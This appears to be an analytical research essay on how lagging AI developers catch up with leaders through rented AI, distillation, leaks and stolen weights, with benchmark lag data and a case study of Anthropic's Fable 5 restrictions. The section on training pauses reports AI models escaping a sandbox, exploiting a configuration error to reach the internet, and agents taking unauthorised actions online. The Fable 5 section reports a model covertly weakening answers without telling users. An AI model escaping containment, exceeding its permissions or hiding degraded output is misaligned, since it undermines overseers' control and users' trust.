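Such a figure doesn't show whether the advantage comes from better datasets, better fine-tuning, stronger models to learn from or better engineers. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company, with those at the 90th percentile using compute about 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Part of that spread comes from models being built for different purposes, but the spread still suggests that a laggard would gain more from knowing what went right in a good company's best models than from knowing its average methods.

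A capable AI could probably rebuild most of the software infrastructure. To train a model by reinforcement learning, a developer needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. Epoch AI thought compute-poor developers would have to build these themselves, because training on another model's answers isn't enough to make a model reason well in many settings. Building environments is largely programming, which current AI does well. But the laggard has to train a model in an environment to learn whether it teaches the right skill, which takes compute.

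AI can also write training data. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suggested organising many AI workers into teams whose combined output is better than any one model's, then training the next model on that output. A laggard could do this with rented AI if its contract allowed it. More thinking is a poor substitute for measurement when the data is about the physical world. Another interviewee gave robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors as examples of fields where researchers need real-world results to check their progress. The best use of abundant AI labour in such fields might be to design laboratories that return results faster, but someone would still have to build them. Similarly, a laggard can collect records of how customers use its product only once it has customers.

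A laggard that rents the leader's AI may get only part of the leader's unwritten know-how. Some of that know-how is skill at running large training jobs and spotting subtle errors, which the AI may have learned from documents and code. The rest is knowledge of what failed. AI researchers tend to have long lists of promising ideas, many of which work in small models but stop helping, or do harm, in large ones. The leader has already run the tests to find out which. The rented AI can propose the same ideas, but the laggard will usually have to test them again.

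Suppose the leader ran 100 large experiments and five worked. A laggard that knows nothing about the results might have to repeat most of the 100, though a better AI would rule out some of the failures in advance. If the laggard found out which five had worked, it could skip the other 95 and save most of the compute.

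## How discoveries leak, and how fast laggards have caught up so far

The second way a laggard can catch up is through spillover, where it obtains the leader's results and can skip some of the research. Renting the leader's AI only helps it do that research faster.

Leaks alone cannot normally carry a laggard past the leader, because the leader already has whatever leaks. If the leader makes ten equally valuable discoveries a month and each one reaches the laggard three months later, the laggard is always missing the latest 30. It passes the leader only if it has more than 30 discoveries of its own that the leader lacks. The speed of a leak matters as much as how much it reveals. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast and leaks still take three months, the laggard is missing 300 discoveries.

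### How knowledge reaches a laggard

Papers and technical reports give a laggard ideas it can use at once. DeepSeek published a form of attention that needs less computation, and its Chinese rival Z.ai adopted it, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a US House committee by a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to each other. Papers often leave out the data, the exact settings and the failed attempts, and everyone can read them. In Kokotajlo's case of mostly public research, publication shortened the leader's lead in time but didn't put the laggard in front. A laggard would gain more if it read the leader's papers and kept its own findings secret, but many of today's laggards release their models with detailed reports, while most of the top American developers keep their models closed.

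Researchers who change employers know things that nobody publishes, including which promising ideas failed in large models. They can't legally take code or data with them, and confidentiality agreements limit what they may tell. Someone who spends three months between jobs also arrives with three-month-old knowledge, which is less useful the faster the leader is moving. If AI systems come to make most of the discoveries, each employee may also know a smaller share of them. A new hire could still help a laggard overtake the leader by bringing an unfinished idea that the laggard completes first. But researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, while others leave poorly funded universities for the richest companies, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

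Just knowing that something works helps a laggard choose which experiments to run. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one man had. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's model, R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

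When the laggard learns of a discovery but not the method behind it, it has to find its own method, which may be better than the leader's. The laggard could then pass the leader, at least until the leader copies the improvement. A discovery that the leader uses internally and never reveals has no such effect.

### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation, or training a model on the leader's answers, transfers skills without the method behind them. It can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

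Distilling a model can take fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs.

How good the copy is depends on its size and on the test. These are the scores of R1 and of smaller models trained on its answers:

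| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest copy keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but it loses nearly two thirds of it on AIME. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation had almost closed the gap.

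All the copies scored below R1 on every test, as expected of models trained to imitate it. To go further, a laggard has to train its model by trial and error on its own tasks, and distillation gives it a better starting point. A laggard can also copy only the models it can use, so a leader that holds back its best model limits how close the copy can get. Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain the progress of Chinese developers, because it improves models only to a limited extent and their published research contains real innovations.

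Stolen weights transfer more at once than any paper or set of answers. The thief can use the leader's model at full capability from the first day and can remove its safeguards, and the leader can't take it back. For research, this raises the thief's access quality, q, to 1, but only until the leader has a better model. If the leader's AI improves tenfold a year and the thief doesn't improve its copy, q falls to 0.32 after six months. The thief then has to steal again or do its own research.

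Stolen weights don't include the method for building the next model. A thief that also took the training code, the data and the records of past experiments would start almost level with the leader in software, and could then pull ahead if it had more compute. This is the only form of spillover that could quickly put a well-equipped laggard ahead, and it would require stealing far more than the weights.

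### How far behind the laggards have been

Most measurements of catch-up compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on machines the developer controls. Developers of open models are a reasonable stand-in for laggards because their best models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, and many of these developers are Chinese companies with much less compute.

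For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open model available and the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Using its earlier data, it had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated reruns that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

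Lags on particular skills have mostly been longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures ability at cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer results on cyber and visual reasoning.

| Skill tested | Models or period covered | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
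| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Cyber (AISI) | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | Models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two cyber results for 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag grew between June and October.

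AISI found that the lag was longer on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a Claude model seven months older that wasn't the best model even when it was released.

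AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations, and warns against applying its findings to other abilities. But automated research, like the simulations, consists of long tasks with many steps. If laggards catch up more slowly on those tasks, a lag measured on short questions will understate how far behind their automated researchers are.

All these lags, like Gan's calendar lag, measure how long ago the leader had the laggard's current abilities. The lead in time is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current abilities, so it can only be forecast, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two can differ widely just after the leader makes a large jump. On another index of general ability, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched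 a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long Z.ai will need to reach that score. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It noted that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

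The true gap may also be larger than public tests suggest, because developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since private testers sometimes reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. Experience with real work also suggests a larger gap, at least for older models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work despite the excitement over its release, but they consider the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding tasks as the closed models.

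These comparisons leave out leaders' unreleased models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the laggard releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. The omission is probably substantial, since METR traced Anthropic's recent gains to three unreleased models.

### Changes at the top

The lead changes often among the leading developers. Epoch AI found that the median time in first place was about seven weeks. By its scores, OpenAI lost the lead to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, regained it in December with GPT-5.2, lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and regained it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Most of the margins were around one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

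Short tenures in first place show that no developer has been able to keep a large lead in released models. They are weaker evidence that laggards catch up, because two developers that improve at the same rate and take turns releasing models will swap places with every release without either gaining on the other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have similar amounts of compute, so these changes were between near equals. The makers of open models, who have far less compute, never took first place in those months.

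The time it takes to follow the leader has also varied with the kind of advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of how well models solve unusual machine-learning problems. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after o1-preview. If a new model takes about three months to train, four months leaves little time to work out a rival's method first. DeepSeek moved quickly partly because it built R1 by further training a model it already had. It may also have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's release, in which case some of what looks like copying was parallel research.

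### How quickly the cost of catching up falls

Catch-up can also be measured in compute. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60x per Year* that the compute needed to match a frontier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year after someone has built it. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's present model in about 7 to 10 months. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would take just over two years.

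Most estimates of software progress are lower. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Many such estimates assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which can't be true if some lead and others lag. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the rate of progress in one of these estimates as much as nine times slower.

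The MIRI figure also measures something different from most earlier work. That work was meant to track each year's most efficient methods, while a catch-up estimate starts from the first model to reach a given level, which may have got there through heavy spending rather than efficiency. A commenter on the MIRI post argued that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people regard as inefficient models trained with a lot of compute. The commenter expected the method to give about the same answer as earlier studies if those two models were excluded.

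Epoch AI's data illustrate the problem. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on the capabilities index after about 5 × 10^26 computing operations of training. Six and a half months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 86 times less compute. But GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August 2025 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Measured against GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 used only 11 times less and scored slightly lower. (The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.)

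The high estimate is still relevant when the leader is wasteful, because copying the result then costs much less than producing it did, but it would overstate a laggard's prospects against an efficient leader. The estimate also includes whatever laggards gain from distillation. If Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, then Anthropic in effect paid part of the cost of Moonshot's models. A laggard that lost access to the leader's outputs might catch up more slowly.

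### Do developers improve more where they are behind?

The most detailed statistical evidence comes from Raman, Fang and Chen's *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026). They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, with separate ones for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each of eight categories, they compared the gap between the old model and its best rival with the new model's improvement over the old one.

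A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin also shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. One developer can hold several of those places, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

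Regression to the mean is one reason to doubt this apparently strong support for the fast follower. Unusually low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If chance gives a model too low a rating in mathematics, its gap looks larger than it is, and its successor seems to have improved more than it did.

Raman and colleagues corrected for this noise and used 116,257 individual votes to check its size. They split the votes randomly into two halves and rated the same models with each half, so any "improvement" from one half to the other was chance. Each additional 10 points of gap in the first half was associated with about 1 point of false improvement, far less than 4.8 points.

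The check rules out noisy voting as the main explanation, but regression to the mean can also come from real differences between models. A developer might release a model that is unusually weak at mathematics, then fix the weakness in the next one without learning anything from a rival. The weakness would appear in both halves of the votes, so splitting them can't detect this. Another of the paper's results suggests that this explains much of the pattern. When Raman and colleagues separated the developer's own weakness from the rival's strength, they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model. If developers had mainly been copying whoever was ahead, a stronger rival should have given them more to copy.

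The narrowing margins on LM Arena are good evidence that laggards can build products people like nearly as much as the leader's, but much weaker evidence about whose AI would do better research. Once two models both answer ordinary questions well, voters have little reason to prefer either, so the ratings converge even if one model is far better at hard research. The same kind of saturation occurred on MATH, where small copies of R1 scored almost as well as the original.

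### The record and automated research

Nearly all of this catch-up happened while people did most of the research. Epoch AI's main series runs from January 2023 to May 2026, and Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026. Epoch AI said the advantage leaders got from running more of the best AI in their own research was perhaps noticeable in April 2026, but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and thought the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

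The capability gap would grow if the lag stayed at four months while progress sped up. If software growth rose from tenfold to 1,000-fold a year, the lag would have to fall to about six weeks to keep the gap constant. AI might help a laggard reconstruct a rival's discovery faster, but it would do less to shorten a training run. So far, the lag on Epoch AI's index has not fallen.

A laggard that matches the leader's model can still have a much smaller research effort. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares AI systems to employees. A country with ten times its rival's compute can run ten times as many of them, even if each is no better than the rival's. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore end up well behind in software even if it copied the leader's AI perfectly, unless the leader's later discoveries kept leaking to it.

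The past lags also had several causes. Chan attributes how close Chinese developers are to the leaders to some combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, distillation and other factors. Throughout the period, leaders sold access to many of their best models to almost anyone, which made distillation easier and helped laggards with their research. Nobody has measured how quickly laggards catch up when the leader stops selling access.

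## Whether the leader sells access, withholds it or slows down

Whitfill's fast follower needs access to GPT-8. Whitfill guessed that people expected OpenAI to ban GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asked whether anyone had argued that OpenAI could legally or technically do this. Anthropic tried something close to such a ban in June 2026.

### Ways to hold back the best AI

People who replied to Whitfill expected leaders to keep their best general model for their own researchers. A leader could then sell a much weaker general model, a very capable model that works only in a narrow field, or products made by its AI. Another suggestion was to sell the best model but limit how much outsiders can use it.

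Selling a weaker or narrower model lowers q, the access quality. Even the world's best model for designing proteins might have a q close to zero for AI research. A company that sells only finished products, such as software its AI has written, sells no research assistance, so its rivals must use their own AI or someone else's.

A limit on use leaves q unchanged but reduces how much research the laggard can buy. If research needs only AI labour and the laggard can buy a quarter of the hours that the leader uses, the effect is the same as having a quarter of the compute. With r at 1, the lead in capability then approaches 4. If the allowance is fixed, the laggard's share also shrinks as the leader's use grows. A tenfold increase in a year would cut it from a quarter to a fortieth.

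Even so, a laggard can probably cope better with a limit on volume than with weaker AI, because it can save the leader's AI for the hardest problems and use a cheaper model for routine coding. It may also be able to evade the limit by opening more accounts, which would not get it a stronger model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each, so a modest cap per customer might not have stopped them.

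OpenAI also hides the full chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer, so that competitors can't train on it. This makes distillation harder, but a laggard can still use the answers in its research.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on several kinds of request. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those filters lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*.

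One of the safeguards was aimed at people building rival models. In the first version of Fable 5's system card, the document in which a developer sets out a new model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pre-training pipelines, designing AI chips or setting up training across many machines. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage. When a request touched on biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier development, but the user would not be told that the answers had been weakened. Anthropic said it might weaken them by rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it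 ran, or slightly retraining the model.

Anthropic's stated reason was concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argued that enforcing the ban automatically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

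Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The figure is small because few customers build frontier models, but the limits could still be severe for those that do. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of traffic, including all the affected requests, the limits would apply to 30% of their traffic. The true share was probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

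The secrecy caused an outcry. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said they strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert accused Anthropic of entrenching its market position and asked why it didn't openly pass AI research requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse, whether its motive was competition or safety, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

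Within two days, Anthropic apologised and did what Lambert had suggested, though it kept the restriction itself. In Claude's apps, flagged requests now visibly go to the most recent Opus model. Software that connects to Claude directly gets a refusal with a reason, and its developers can choose to have the request passed on automatically. Anthropic said it had originally hidden the safeguard because a visible one has to withstand probing, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to build (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

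The change mattered to laggards. If Fable 5 visibly refuses, a laggard can switch to the next-best model available to it and loses only the difference in capability. A hidden limit can do more harm because the laggard doesn't know that it should switch. It might spend an expensive training run on a bad suggestion, or abandon a good idea because Fable 5 wrote poor code to test it. The laggard could then do worse with Fable 5 than with a weaker model without a hidden limit.

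It is less clear how much research the visible limits prevent. In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026), Chan, the China specialist at Brookings, said Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own model development with Anthropic's latest model. Many had bought Claude from unofficial resellers, sometimes for a tenth of the list price, but this doesn't avoid the new filters, which examine the request itself.

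But Anthropic aimed the filter narrowly, and much of AI research is ordinary software engineering. A laggard could probably still get help with debugging and data analysis, and might be able to split a suspicious project into harmless-looking pieces. And Chan spoke the week of the launch, before developers had much time to look for ways around the filter.

Governments can cut off access too. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a secondary source that archives the system card, access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. The interruption can't have lasted very long, since Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1, on general sale by September.

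Later models made being refused less of a setback for a laggard. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic pitched Opus 5, released in July, as at least as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. Since Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the newest Opus model, a laggard that triggered the filter would now get Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. It isn't clear whether Anthropic kept the restriction in later versions of Fable. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describe its biology and cyber safeguards but don't mention frontier model development.

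### What a refusal costs the laggard

The need for revenue gives a leader good reason to sell its best model, but only a weak reason to include rivals among the customers. A leader that keeps the model internal gives up all the revenue from selling it, which could have bought chips. Refusing only the requests that would help rivals loses much less revenue. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, and estimated that its restriction on Fable 5 affected only 0.03% of traffic.

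Filters also reduce trust and raise false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. Still, a leader that can recognise requests from rivals can refuse them and keep most of its income.

If the leader refuses to sell access, a laggard loses only the difference between the leader's AI and the best alternative available to it. Suppose another developer sells an AI that is 80% as good at research as the leader's best, and the laggard's own AI is only 30% as good. The laggard's q then falls from 1 to 0.8, rather than to 0.3, because it can buy from the other developer. With equal compute and r at 1, the leader's capability approaches 1.25 times the laggard's. The refusal also gives the leader's competitor a new customer.

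In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, an Anthropic executive told Goldman. But Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, so a laggard whose requests were blocked could turn to another model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

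As with a delayed release, a gap of a few months lowers q more when progress is faster. A laggard can keep using open-weight models it has already downloaded, whatever others decide, but these have been about four months behind on average. A four-month gap gives a q of 0.46 if software improves tenfold a year and 0.1 if it improves 1,000-fold.

A leader facing competition can still keep its best AI for itself, because it only needs to sell a model slightly better than its rivals' products to win customers. If its rivals do the same, the best model on the market could be much weaker than the best one inside the labs. A leader that is short of chips has another reason to hold back, because chips that are serving customers can't run its AI's research at the same time. As the AI gets better at research, customers will have to pay more to make selling worthwhile.

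If every developer near the frontier refused to help laggards, open-weight models would be the best a laggard could get. Any one of those developers could earn money by selling access anyway, but it would be helping a competitor catch up with it as well as with the leader. A developer that is already losing ground and needs the income would probably be the most tempted to sell.

### Howard's proposal

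Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, thought that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed that the developer with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that this would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, but he thought that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by restricting its own use of that model.

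The frontier would still advance under this rule, because other developers could use the top model to overtake its owner. Suppose two developers have equal compute, λ and β are both 1, and the leader was doubling its software level every six months. The leader stops at level 10, and the rival, at level 8, uses the leader's AI. The rival passes level 10 after about 1.7 months and must then abstain, while the former leader can use the rival's model. If they keep swapping places, each works half the time, so the frontier advances at half its former speed. With five evenly matched developers, only one has to abstain at a time, so the frontier slows by only a fifth.

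These figures assume that the leader's research stops completely. Howard's rule would let the leader continue research with its staff and older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. The frontier would slow most when the leader was far ahead, because the others would need longer to catch up.

Howard's claim about the imbalance of power holds up better, because the rule slows the leader and gives every laggard full access. The capability gap therefore closes faster than it would under equal access.

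The rule gives developers a reason to avoid first place. An unreleased model has no public ranking, so a developer could release a model that came second and use a better one internally. The top-ranked developer also changes every few weeks, and its lead is often smaller than the measurement error, so it would often be unclear who had to abstain. And the rule would give the best AI to developers with poor safeguards, which Anthropic said it was trying to prevent.

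Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which resembles the first half of the proposal. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself which projects qualify. It hasn't promised to give anyone else the model during those two weeks, so laggards benefit only from the delay.

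### After a follower takes the lead

A follower that passes the leader has to decide whether to sell the former leader access to its AI. Suppose it got ahead because it has 20% more compute, and λ and β are both 1. If it sells equal access, its capability settles at 1.2 times the former leader's. If it refuses, each developer relies on its own AI, and the new leader's software level grows 20% faster than the former leader's. If the former leader doubles its level every six months, the lead then widens by about 32% a year.

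A follower that publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, can't deny anyone access to the model. The former leader could download it and run it on all its chips. If the former leader had far more compute than the follower, it would probably retake the lead within a generation or two. An open-weight developer that wanted to stay in first place would need to stop publishing its best models, or at least delay their release.

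### Pauses and other costs of being in front

The leader faces some problems before anyone else. Its models are the first to show new dangerous abilities, its weights are the most worth stealing, and regulators and journalists watch it most closely. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their training over safety or security.

OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The main pause lasted two weeks, although the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, September 2026, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI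 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company now bars internet access during frontier training (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*), so some of the burden continues.

Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning over the summer after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed. Anthropic then postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

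| Interruption | Length | Ended? | Share of a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks for the main pause | Yes | About 11% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October | About 9% |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 6 weeks | No, planned until January | At least 34% |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and said that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, but nearly half of a three-month lead over a US rival. Open-weight models have recently lagged by four months on average, so no single pause was long enough to erase a typical lead over their developers, though several in a row could be.

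The last column overstates what the leaders lost, because none of them stopped all research. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for improvements until January and use them in the delayed training run. But the new model will start helping with research at least six weeks later than planned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, a loss that a count of days doesn't include.

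Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, so a laggard could keep using them while the next one was on hold. For an upper bound on the laggard's gain, suppose a leader at capability level 10 stops completely for six weeks, while a rival at level 8 has the same compute and the same access to the leader's AI. If the leader had been doubling its level every six months, the rival reaches about 9.6, and the leader's level falls from 1.25 times the rival's to 1.04 times. If the leader had kept going, its level would still be about 1.2 times the rival's.

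Holding back a release can make it harder for laggards to catch up in research. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He presumably meant its lead over competing products. If Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos during those four months while most laggards could not, the delay cost the company sales but slowed laggards' efforts to catch up in research.

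The effect of a training pause also depends on whether the laggard pauses at the same level, and for how long. If the leader pauses for six weeks and the laggard later has to do the same, the lead in time shrinks by six weeks and then returns to what it was. The laggard gains permanently only if it skips the pause or finishes it faster. It may well finish faster, because it can learn from the leader's safety work. For example, OpenAI found unknown flaws in open-source software while testing its own security and reported them to the software's maintainers, so other developers can install the fixes without finding the flaws themselves.

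Some of the time the leader spends on security also protects its lead. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A thief who got the weights of Anthropic's best internal model would immediately have the same access to it as Anthropic, which could shrink Anthropic's lead more than a six-week delay would.

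The same filing warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay didn't worry investors. Tech Trenches makes the more serious objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts, so a rival has to take Anthropic's word for how much ground it has gained.

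## What this means for keeping a decisive lead

The leaders lost a few weeks to the pauses of 2026, out of leads that lasted months. If recursive self-improvement made a lead permanent, the leader could pause for much longer, and its rivals would have much more to fear. Whitfill was disputing views like Amodei's that recursive self-improvement could make the US lead over China permanent.

### The lock-in claim

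Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition between the United States and China, states the claim most fully. Anthropic argues that a country with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements. As AI does more of the research, those improvements also produce better researchers, so the "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Anthropic thinks it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then have no models comparable to the best US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

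For the claim to hold, the United States and its allies would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, prevent distillation and restrict access to US models. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario, Chinese developers are only a few months behind in 2028, partly because they kept using US models for their own AI research. Anthropic therefore agrees with Whitfill that a laggard can use the leader's AI to catch up, and treats this as a reason to withhold US models from Chinese developers, with whom it competes.

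This claim is about a country's lead. First place has changed hands about every seven weeks, so the US could lead for years without any one company staying ahead.

Anthropic puts the present US lead at several months or more. Faster progress alone wouldn't lengthen it, since the delay between two isolated, identical developers stays fixed. Chinese developers would fall 12 to 24 months behind only if they took longer than US developers did to move from one level of capability to the next. Anthropic expects a shortage of chips to cause this, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

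That may not be enough if Chinese developers can still use the best US models. With full access, r at 1 and an elevenfold difference in research compute, the long-run formula gives an elevenfold lead in software. That is a lead of about 12 months if software improves tenfold a year, but only about four months if it improves 1,000-fold a year. Without access or leaks, and with λ also at 1, the laggard's software would grow only an eleventh as fast as the leader's, and the lead would keep lengthening. Keeping a 12-month lead through an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on keeping the leader's AI and discoveries from the laggard.

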